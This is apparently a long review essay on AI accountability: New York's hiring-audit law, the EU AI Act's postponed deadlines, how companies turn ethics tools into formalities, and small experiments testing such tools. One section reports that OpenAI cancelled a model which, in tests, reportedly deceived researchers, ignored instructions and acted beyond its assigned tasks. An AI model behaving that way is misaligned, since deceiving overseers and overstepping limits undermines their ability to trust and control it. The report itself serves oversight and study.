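The main difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy identical software from the hiring firm, and only the one that said it gave the ranking the most weight would need an audit. An applicant cannot check what either employer does. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

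The published results were mostly favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a related study, however, people who carried out these audits said that many hiring tools failed the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an unfavourable audit, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year and the audit might help someone win a discrimination case worth more than that.

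### What the published audits leave out

Employers that do publish an audit have considerable freedom over its contents. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law leaves auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors gain access to a system, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits published by early November 2024. The audits were in 44 reports, which took the researchers hundreds of hours to find.

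Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. But the law allows employers that use the same tool to combine their data, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Another 16% used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores can't show how the tool treats anyone.

Missing information was an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

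Lowest possible selection rate = selected applicants in the group ÷ (known applicants in the group + unknown applicants)

Highest possible selection rate = (selected applicants in the group + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants in the group + unknown applicants)

The hiring firm's model shortlisted 100 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 18% ÷ 20%, or 0.9. Suppose another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women. If the model rejected every one, the rate for women would be 90 ÷ 700, or about 13%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If it shortlisted every one, the rate would be 290 ÷ 700, or about 41%. The audit's ratio of 0.9 is therefore compatible with a wide range of actual shortlisting rates for women.

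Among audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, the lowest possible ratio under this method was below 0.8 in 70% of cases. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The calculation shows that many of the favourable results were less certain than they appeared, but it does not show that the tools discriminated.

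Even without any allowance for the unknown applicants, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study's figure of nine low ratios out of 386 is much lower partly because it counts individual ratios, and an audit can contain dozens. The later study also covered many more audits.

Some auditors nevertheless used reassuring labels. One stated that tools had "passed" its standards, although demographic data were missing for most applicants. The law requires results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so the hiring firm could also publish an accurate audit with a ratio of 0.9 that leaves out career gaps, age and disability.

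### How the city enforced the law

A regulator can correct some of these problems if it reads the audits closely. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, whose office examines how public bodies perform, published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department in charge found one case of non-compliance in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

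The department relied on complaints to find violations, but many complaints may never have reached it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's information line with questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not get through to the department. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to make most of the recommended changes. These include better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could help the department check an employer's claim that its software falls outside the law, since employers that make this claim have usually published no audit for it to review.

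One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law. The researchers think the law is most likely to help by making employers record and discuss what their tools do, which may lead some to abandon them. But they point out that nobody knows whether applicants are better off, because the human recruiters who replace a tool may be more biased and don't have to be audited.

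### The AI Act's new dates and the White House Accord

The European Union's AI Act requires more than New York's law. Companies that develop high-risk systems, including hiring software, must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Some organisations must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Bogucka and colleagues list these organisations as public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or life and health insurance risks. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software would not normally have to make this assessment.

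The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

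The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but some will use it to put off the work. Deng and colleagues argue that governments can use the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build their capacity for responsible AI work. They also want rules that put real accountability ahead of correct procedure. Some toolmakers have similar aims. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) describes how British academics and a team from an Italian company developed a guide that helps practitioners comply with the Act and consider wider social questions.

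In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadline implements part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies made with President Trump in September.

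Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. New York's experience suggests the details will matter a great deal. An auditor who can test a model directly will learn more than one who only reads the company's documents, and a company that can keep an unfavourable report private has less reason to act on it.

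### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had tested internally. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. During tests, it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given.

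Outsiders can conclude that OpenAI found faults in testing that it considered serious, and that someone had the authority to cancel a planned launch because of them. This is better evidence of a working review than a long list of approvals, which a careless board could also produce. The company also probably wouldn't give up a major product in a competitive market just to look responsible.

It is harder to tell how strict the review was. "The bar" could be a threshold that OpenAI set before the tests or a judgement it made after seeing the results. Commercial interests may also have favoured the same decision as safety, because customers would not want a model that ignores instructions and uses their software without permission. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that put other people at risk. It also does not show how many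 faults the tests missed, or whether OpenAI kept using the model internally.

Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his AI newsletter (*AI #195*, 2026) that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The refusal may have given the company time to correct the faults, but the newer model may also have improved more on the tests than in ordinary use. Outsiders could judge this better if they could compare both models' results on the same tests and knew what threshold each had to meet and when OpenAI set it.

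## How organisations turn ethics tools into formalities

OpenAI gave up a planned launch after its tests, but in many companies a team can complete every required form and release the product unchanged. This can happen without bad faith, because staff may like an ethics tool but lack the time, money or authority to act on what they find with it.

### Policies on paper and work in practice

Sociologists described this problem long before AI ethics tools existed. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources and improve an organisation's chances of survival, but they may be of little use in its everyday work, or may even obstruct it. The organisation can live with this conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the structure while letting staff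 carry on much as before.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school whose principal announces a plan to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if teachers do follow the plan, the school may play down any measurement of whether pupils learn more.

Decoupling can therefore mean that staff ignore a policy, or that they follow it and it achieves nothing. At the invented firm that ranks job applicants, the team might never open the impact assessment, or might fill it in carefully and then launch the model unchanged. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second problem. Outsiders readily condemn a company that ignores its own policy, but they can't easily measure what an ethics policy achieves. If the company only counts completed forms, it won't notice that the policy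 achieves nothing.

Most of the direct evidence from AI companies comes from two sets of interviews. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and attended about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies, which ranged in size from about 300 to about 300,000 employees.

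Both studies took place before the AI Act became law and rely mainly on what ethics staff say about their colleagues. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The most sensitive cases may therefore be missing.

### Deadlines and pay that reward shipping

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that most product teams were friendly and said they wanted to help, but problems arose when helping would delay a launch. Product managers control a project's time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to impress investors. One former ethics worker recalled the typical response as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch". Promotions also depend on meeting those dates and improving the company's key metrics, so an engineer who stops to investigate a possible harm may risk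 their career.

Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when few remedies were still practical. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about a company that introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its main products, and broke other systems in the process. One participant thought product teams would choose this kind of quick fix "9 times out of 10" if ethics staff weren't involved.

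Participants in Ali and colleagues' study had good experiences reviewing products at the idea stage, because the team could still change direction. Some participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had agreed shared performance targets with product teams, or spread the fixes over several releases. Spreading out fixes makes agreement easier, but it also lets a company ship a product with faults it knows about. Participants who worked on generative AI said their companies had already known about some of the problems that made the news after release.

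In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) argues more broadly that competition weakens ethical oversight even where a company keeps its principles, committees and review procedures, because reviewers have less time and less power to challenge a decision. The interviews fit this account, but his own evidence is weak. He used public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which reveal little about how those companies make decisions. All four also faced intense competition, so he could not compare them with a company that faced less.

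### Measures that become targets

Many technology companies organise their work around a "North Star" metric, the number they most want to raise, such as revenue or monthly users. Ethical concerns are at a disadvantage under this system because possible harms are uncertain and hard to count. An intern who spoke to Ali and colleagues had worked at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His job was to look for proof that the company would lose more by ignoring harm than by slowing its product down. He never saw such proof, and without it the company kept trying to increase engagement.

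Ethics staff respond by looking for numbers of their own, which can turn into targets. When one participant recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, the engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" If the company picks 80%, the engineers know when they can stop and have less reason to ask whether the measure suits the product. One practitioner had warned Madaio and colleagues that numerical items would be easy to game. The later interviews confirm that engineers want a target, but they don't show how often engineers game one.

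In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) argues that model cards and similar practices make AI ethics look legitimate by quantifying it, which pushes aside people's lived experience. The hiring firm's report, for example, might have a column for shortlisting rates but no place for a letter from a rejected mother. Widder would keep measurement, but he proposes technical practices that make clear what they can't capture.

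The remedy that Ahlawat and colleagues describe in most detail is to build ethical measures into software that engineers already use. Companies routinely run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Some ethics teams added fairness or toxicity measures to this software, so that engineers saw them next to the business results without extra work. Somebody is then much more likely to notice a problem, but as one participant said, "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

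Measures based on the number of users affected also put small groups at a disadvantage. An engineer wanted to promote good local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not improve its main metrics. The hiring firm might likewise resist work to help women with long career gaps if they are too few to affect its main metrics.

### Responsibility without authority

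Ethics teams usually have to ask for access to products that other teams own. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study belonged to a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to search the company for one to work on. Another participant, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, was asked to reduce the harms of a major product three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

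Ethics staff had much more freedom to measure problems than to get them fixed, because measuring a problem doesn't put a product launch at risk. Some were content with this because they thought product managers, who also have to consider costs and the benefits to users, should make the final decision. This division of labour is reasonable if managers have some incentive to act on what they learn, but many had none. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The figure sounds worse than it is, since it would include auditors who had only one recommendation ignored.

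Without authority, ethics staff had to rely on persuasion and personal contacts. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product". Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology firms about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team at their company.

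The staff also bore the risk of objecting. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel its launch, and said "there were really no protections in place for me". Many participants thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist and the lead author of the datasheet proposal, whose departure from Google made headlines. Ali and colleagues did not measure how often companies punish people who object, but fear of punishment can be enough to stop staff from recording a concern on a form.

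Some companies have tried to make review compulsory before release instead of relying on persuasion. Ahlawat and colleagues describe one such process that began as an optional service, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to find teams willing to use it. It became compulsory once senior leaders supported it. Lawyers could be even more effective allies. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, this would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement".

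### Tools adopted for publicity

In March 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on applying its AI principles. The members were unpaid, would meet four times a year and could only make recommendations, which Google would have been free to ignore. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after criticism of its membership. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites scholars who warn that companies can publish ethics statements as a substitute for real accountability.

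It is much easier to show that an ethics body lacks power than to show that a company created it for publicity. The founders of a weak council may have hoped it would become stronger. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study pointed out that her team must have had some support from leaders, or it would never have existed. The team still lacked staff, time and the power to require changes.

A company's concern for its reputation can also help its ethics staff. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams accepted changes more readily during elections, public unrest and bad publicity. One engineer's method for telling different kinds of sensitive content apart in such periods led to a broader project not tied to any crisis. Ethics staff gain most from these periods if they have a proposal ready, because their extra influence usually disappears when the crisis ends.

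### Vague rules that companies define for themselves

Laws can produce empty formalities too. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. The laws did not specify exactly what employers had to do, so companies devised their own measures, such as anti-discrimination offices and written policies. A company could adopt these without making hiring or promotion any fairer. Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that a law is meant to control end up deciding what it means.

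*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applies this idea to privacy. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell privacy products, watched product demonstrations and read industry literature. He concluded that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections". His examples include weak training courses, audits and paper trails.

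European data protection law can leave companies a lot of room for interpretation. It allows a company to process personal data if this serves the company's "legitimate interests", but does little to define those interests, so the company's own lawyers and compliance staff are the first to interpret the phrase. Ahlawat and colleagues, summarising Waldman, describe how courts can come to accept such interpretations. Judges first mention a company's policies and procedures, then treat them as relevant to whether it obeyed the law, and finally accept them as proof that it did.

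Ahlawat and colleagues expect the same to happen with vague AI laws, but this is still mostly a prediction. The closest observed case is New York's hiring law, which leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. Neither interview study looked at courts. The evidence is better for the effects of deadlines, metrics and a lack of authority, which people who work on AI have described from experience. Claims about companies' motives rest largely on outsiders' interpretations of what the companies did.

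The usual proposal is more specific standards, with punishment for companies that break them. Participants in both studies thought legal penalties would make leaders take ethics seriously, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that the threat of regulation was already the most effective way to change a product team's behaviour. However, some of Ali and colleagues' participants worried about crude rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

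Legal pressure can narrow what an ethics team works on. One team that had worked on explaining AI decisions moved to legal compliance, and a member complained that it now served the company and "not … the people who are actually going to be using these products". A specific rule can get a neglected problem fixed, but the team may have less time for problems the law doesn't mention.

### Do toolkits leave power untouched?

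In *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, Hollanek (2024) argues that the tools themselves are partly at fault. Drawing on earlier reviews, he concludes that most toolkits rest on a reduced idea of ethics, which limits their ability to bring about change or challenge the status quo. In his view, ethics cannot become a box-ticking exercise for engineers and should not be separated from politics.

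In the hiring firm's case, this argument implies that a toolkit would show an engineer how to compare shortlisting rates but would not cover whether employers should use such software at all, who profits from it, or why applicants have no say. Hollanek prefers some alternative toolkits that draw on feminist theory and critical design, a tradition that uses design to question assumptions. He does not want people to give up on toolkits, but he warns against overstating how much they can change.

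Defenders of ethics tools argue that even a narrow, technical procedure can shift power by giving staff an accepted occasion to object, as the practitioners who helped design the fairness checklist hoped. An office created for appearances may also gain influence over time as its staff make allies and its procedures become routine.

Hollanek's description fits the toolkits that Wong and colleagues examined, most of which presented ethics as technical work. The interviews also support part of his conclusion, because ethics staff made progress by presenting harms as product faults or legal risks and had little success otherwise. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that if fairness work had no legal urgency and seriously hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

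An ethics tool may be limited by the organisation's rules rather than by its design. A fairness measure is purely technical, but it becomes a source of power if a reviewer can block a release because of it. Feminist discussion cards may help a team ask better questions, but they don't give a junior engineer any more authority. An organisation that wants to change who makes decisions has to change its rules, whichever toolkit it adopts.

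Some evidence also supports the defenders' reply. In companies with established release reviews, teams expected questions about harm and had to think about them in advance. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to point out data that a team might have cherry-picked, and reviewers could require essential changes before release. A few of Ali and colleagues' participants worked at companies where a compulsory impact assessment could send a product to a committee for approval, and they generally supported this. Others doubted that a checklist would change much by itself but thought it could alert expert reviewers, who would then talk to the team.

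But these are mostly the opinions of people who carry out such reviews, and neither study compared similar products with and without reviews. A formal step also has limits when a company badly wants the product. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. It had enough standing to get a compromise, but the product team chose the terms, keeping the feature it wanted to sell and accepting stricter rules elsewhere.

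Researchers disagree in the same way about the history of privacy offices. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research finding that privacy officers created new norms inside their companies, with internal audits and dedicated engineering teams. Waldman thinks companies constrain these staff so tightly that their work serves corporate surveillance. Both could be right about different companies, or about different decisions in the same company. A formal step seems most likely to help where a law, a senior leader or a public crisis already strengthens the staff's position.

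### Whether there is a gap between principles and practice

In their November 2026 study of AI projects against human trafficking, Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle means by dealing with particular data, users and problems. They reject the assumption, made in many of these arguments, that an organisation has clear principles and fails to put them into practice. Many of the choices involved look technical, but someone who decides which signs of forced labour a computer should count, for instance, is also deciding which workers it will miss.

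People with the same broad aim can disagree about what it requires. One participant who investigated trafficking with data from the dark web regarded strict data protection as "kind of a hindrance to the cause". Another, who also worked with law enforcement, thought that identifying individuals was far riskier, and that limits on it were "completely justified for human rights". Both could fill in a privacy form sincerely and reach opposite conclusions, so a manager who suspected either of superficial compliance would be wrong.

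A software developer in the study thought ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied a technology, because its creator could not know how people would use it. More training in ethical principles might not change his mind, since he already recognised the concern and had assigned it to someone else. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend different remedies for different failures. People who don't notice a harm need to hear from those who understand it. A team that notices a harm but prioritises something else should record whose interests it put first and why. People who want to act need money, time and a mandate. For example, one researcher could refuse to share information about victims with the police because her unit's official task was protection.

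This correction is useful because it explains why a company can't fix every failure with another form. Do-Ngoc and Carmel warn that a checklist alone may be too rigid for judgements that change as a project develops. But some of their cases look like an ordinary gap between principle and practice. One researcher didn't need a new understanding of responsibility, because she already knew that she should work closely with affected people. She had no resources to do it. The study is also too small to show how common each kind of failure is.

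### Signs of engagement and form-filling

No single sign reliably separates ethical engagement from superficial compliance, but the most useful signs relate to what happened to a concern after someone raised it.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The design changed after the review | The discussion affected the product | The team may have planned the change anyway, or made a cosmetic one. A team can also engage seriously and keep its design. |
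| The record includes disagreement | People felt able to object | A team can invent a mild objection and answer it. Real objectors may prefer to speak in private. |
| Answers match those on earlier forms | Somebody copied them without thinking | Similar products may have the same risks. A language model can also reword a copied answer. |
| The reviewers never refuse anything | Approval is automatic | Teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the formal decision. |
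| Teams start the form just before launch | The answers came too late to matter | The team may have discussed the risks months earlier and written them down at the end. |

Changed designs are probably the strongest of these signs, but they miss some important successes, such as a team's decision not to collect photographs or link two databases. Do-Ngoc and Carmel point out that an assessment of the finished system won't detect such decisions, and they suggest that teams document the alternatives they rejected and why. This would make good decisions easier to see, but a careless team could treat the documentation as another formality.

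Records of disagreement are least reliable where people are afraid. Four of the 25 people who spoke to Ali and colleagues declined to be recorded, even though the researchers promised anonymity. Employees are unlikely to be bolder on a form their manager will read. A file with no objections could come from a team that agreed or one that had learned to keep quiet, and an outsider would have to talk to its members in private to find out which.

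A record without refusals is weak evidence that an ethics board is a formality until the board has handled a good number of cases. Suppose a careful board would refuse 5% of proposals, and that cases are independent. The chance that it approves 40 in a row is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so such a run would not be very suspicious. If 10% of proposals deserved refusal, the chance would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and the run would be hard to explain by luck. Outsiders rarely know how many proposals deserved refusal, so it helps to ask how many the board sent back for changes and whether anyone checked that the teams made them.

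Someone with access to a company's records could choose 20 past concerns at random and trace each one from the first discussion to the released product. This would take longer than counting forms, and it would still miss every concern that nobody wrote down. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest an easier check for companies that already measure bias automatically, which is to count how often they approve an update that exceeds the permitted limit. A high count would be a clear warning, but a low one could mean either that teams are fixing their products or that the company has set the limit so loosely that updates rarely exceed it.

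## Tests of whether ethics tools change decisions

A company can check its records to see whether anyone acted on a concern, but the records can't show whether people would have acted without the ethics tool. Finding that out requires comparing people who use the tool with similar people who don't. Researchers have run several such comparisons, but most were small, and most ended before anybody had built or released anything.

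### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, distinguish three things an evaluation can measure. Usability is how easily the intended users can work with a tool. Efficacy is whether the tool can produce the intended result under ideal conditions, such as a laboratory experiment. Effectiveness is how far it produces that result in ordinary work.

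Suppose the firm that ranks job applicants is choosing a checklist. The checklist is usable if the firm's data scientists can complete it in 20 minutes without help. It has efficacy if people who receive it in an experiment find the model's penalty for career gaps more often than people who don't. It is effective only if it leads the firm's own teams to remove the penalty, even when a launch date is approaching and a product manager thinks the model is good enough.

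A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Many ethics tools are meant to interrupt people's normal work, so a team may find a tool awkward because it makes them stop and think. If a tool is very convenient, people may rely on it too much.

### What toolmakers usually check

In late 2022, Berman and colleagues compiled a list of 243 tools and chose 27 that varied in type, maker and stage of development. They analysed 37 publications about those 27 tools. Most of the evaluations were small usability studies based on interviews, workshops or sessions in which people thought aloud as they tried the tool. In three publications, the toolmakers described their experience of using their own tools.

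Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two studied what their authors called "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. A third asserted that its workshop guide was effective, and the fourth pointed out that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed. Berman and colleagues did not choose their 27 tools at random, so the four-in-37 figure cannot be generalized to all ethics tools. But they tried to include widely adopted ones, which makes the lack of evidence more troubling.

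The evaluations also tended to study one person working alone. In one evaluation, participants reviewed an analysis supposedly done by a colleague and then made the decision themselves, as if they led the team. This design is convenient for researchers, but it leaves out the manager whom a real data scientist would have to persuade.

The emphasis on usability has practical causes. Toolmakers have little money, and companies rarely let outsiders watch their teams at work. Berman and colleagues also cite a complaint from research on software design that reviewers expect a usability study, even a flawed one, before they accept a paper.

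Kuehnert and colleagues found that only 82 of the 226 tools in their survey (36.3%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked usability or effectiveness. They accepted even weak evidence, such as a hypothetical case study or a test of whether the code worked. Model cards, for example, qualified with two hypothetical examples. But they considered only each tool's own documentation, so a tool that other researchers tested later could still count as unchecked. They suspect that few organisations would look for those later studies.

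### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

One way to study decisions is to ask people what they would do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer.

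A random half of the participants read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other half read that the ACM code was the backbone, and received a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 short scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that developers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

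The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when regulators were testing them. In response, 21 of the 49 professionals who had the code (43%) were willing to write software that would evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not have it (38%).

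This null result does not prove that the code has no effect. Given the margin of error around the five-point gap, the code could make developers anywhere from 13 points less willing to cheat to 24 points more willing. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have found a difference. Both groups had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement and can't show whether either works better than no statement at all.

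The vignettes limit what the study can show. They told participants what each dilemma was, so the study could not detect whether a document helps people notice problems. They also measured intentions rather than behavior. A real developer might find a third option, or might give in to a manager after saying on a questionnaire that they would refuse.

Still, the result counts against the idea that reading good principles is enough. Participants had nothing to lose by giving the ethical answer, yet reading the code did not detectably make them more likely to give it. The result is much weaker evidence against a checklist of questions about a team's own product, or against a code that an employee can cite when refusing an order. In other professions, several studies of codes have found fewer unethical decisions, and others have found no effect.

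McNamara and colleagues did find one difference, between students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they had recognised any news stories and those who didn't. None of the 19 who mentioned it was willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who knew about the scandal may already have cared more about ethics, but the finding suggested that a memorable example might influence people more than a list of principles.

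### Prompts and stories about possible harms

Two later experiments used AI to give practitioners specific examples of harm. Farsight is a tool for people who prototype AI applications by writing prompts for a language model. It shows news reports of related incidents next to the prompt and suggests possible uses of the application, who each use could affect, and how it might harm them. Users can edit these suggestions and add their own.

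The evaluation in *Farsight* (2024) involved 42 people at Google. They first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. Each then considered a program that detects toxic text, using one of three tools, assigned at random: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined existing guidance on anticipating harm. Finally, they spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an article summariser, again without help.

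| Tool used in the middle task (14 people each) | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Document of existing guidance | −0.14 |

Participants who had used either version of Farsight listed more harms afterwards, even though they no longer had the tool. Many also went from asking how the software might fail to asking who would use it and for what.

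It is less clear that their lists were better. Seven people experienced in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the study, rated how likely and severe each harm was without knowing which tool the participant had used. The average ratings did not change significantly for any tool. The raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale.

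The study measured only what harms people noticed immediately after using Farsight, not whether they changed an application. Some participants thought about remedies without being asked, and one said they would reconsider whether the toxicity detector was worth building. Others felt anxious because the tool showed them problems but not what to do about them. One participant warned that "people have an empathy quota", which a long list of harms might use up.

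People who volunteer for such studies may also be unusually interested in ethics. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to reach practitioners who were not interested in responsible AI (RAI). They first observed meetings at a technology organisation whose governance team offered templates, training and personal coaching. Data scientists still did the minimum. One team filled in its templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. When asked about a project's risks, one data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

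Nahar and colleagues suspected that famous cases of racial and gender bias had taught practitioners to think of responsible AI as somebody else's concern. They therefore built a system that writes "sticky stories", short, surprising accounts of severe harm caused by the practitioner's own product. In one example, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee trapped inside.

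To test the stories, they recruited 29 practitioners through advertisements about evaluating machine learning, which did not emphasise ethics. Each participant completed two parts of an impact assessment for one of their own projects, the first without any stories. For the second, participants received either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones of similar length, which a language model had written from a simple instruction.

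| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first part, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on the second part, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed in the second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The ordinary stories led to little new thinking. One participant picked the most relevant one and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it?" Participants who read sticky stories took longer and more often questioned their own assumptions. The five participants who were already committed to responsible AI behaved much the same with either kind of story.

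This is fairly good evidence that the content of a prompt affects how seriously people treat a form. Both groups saw their stories in the second part, so practice or tiredness can't easily explain the difference between them. But extra time can reflect confusion as well as thought, and the sticky group still listed only about one more harm per person. The stories might also draw attention to dramatic harms and away from more likely ones. In a separate quality check, 89% of the sticky stories were relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones.

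Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had done anything as a result. Nine replied, including six who had read sticky stories. Those six mostly described specific changes, such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection. Nobody checked these accounts, and people who had made a change were probably more likely to reply.

Newer experiments remain small. *PerspectiveCoach* (2026) describes an AI system that guides developers through exercises in seeing a design from marginalised users' point of view. Its evaluation, which included a controlled experiment with 18 professional developers, relied on surveys of how much developers felt they had reflected and on analysis of their conversations.

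### A trial that measured finished models

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) went further in *Biased Programmers?* by examining what people built. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. The researchers knew the true scores, so they could measure each program's errors on 20,000 new people. They also tested whether changing only an applicant's gender changed the prediction.

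They randomly assigned the engineers to four main groups:

- The first received training data that represented the population badly, as real data often does.
- The second received data without this problem.
- The third received the flawed data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data.

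Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. The paper helped engineers who understood it to reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice, so the fourth group's programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

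The trial showed that sound advice can do more harm than good if most people fail to apply it. A reader survey alone might have shown only that this paper was clear and useful. The trial also suggests that a company might reduce bias more by paying for better data than by adding another document, at least when unrepresentative data is the main cause.

The setting still differed from ordinary work. About 80% of the participants were taking a machine-learning course and wrote the program as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. They had good reasons to make accurate predictions, but they had no customers waiting for a launch or colleagues to persuade. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their results may be specific to this setting.

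### Why researchers rarely measure harm

Ideally, researchers testing an ethics tool would count the people harmed, as they count deaths and complications in surgical trials. AI companies seldom have equivalent records, and a pattern of unfair rejections by hiring software may emerge only after years, when the firm has replaced the model. If rejections become fairer, the cause could be an ethics checklist, new training data or a different mix of applicants.

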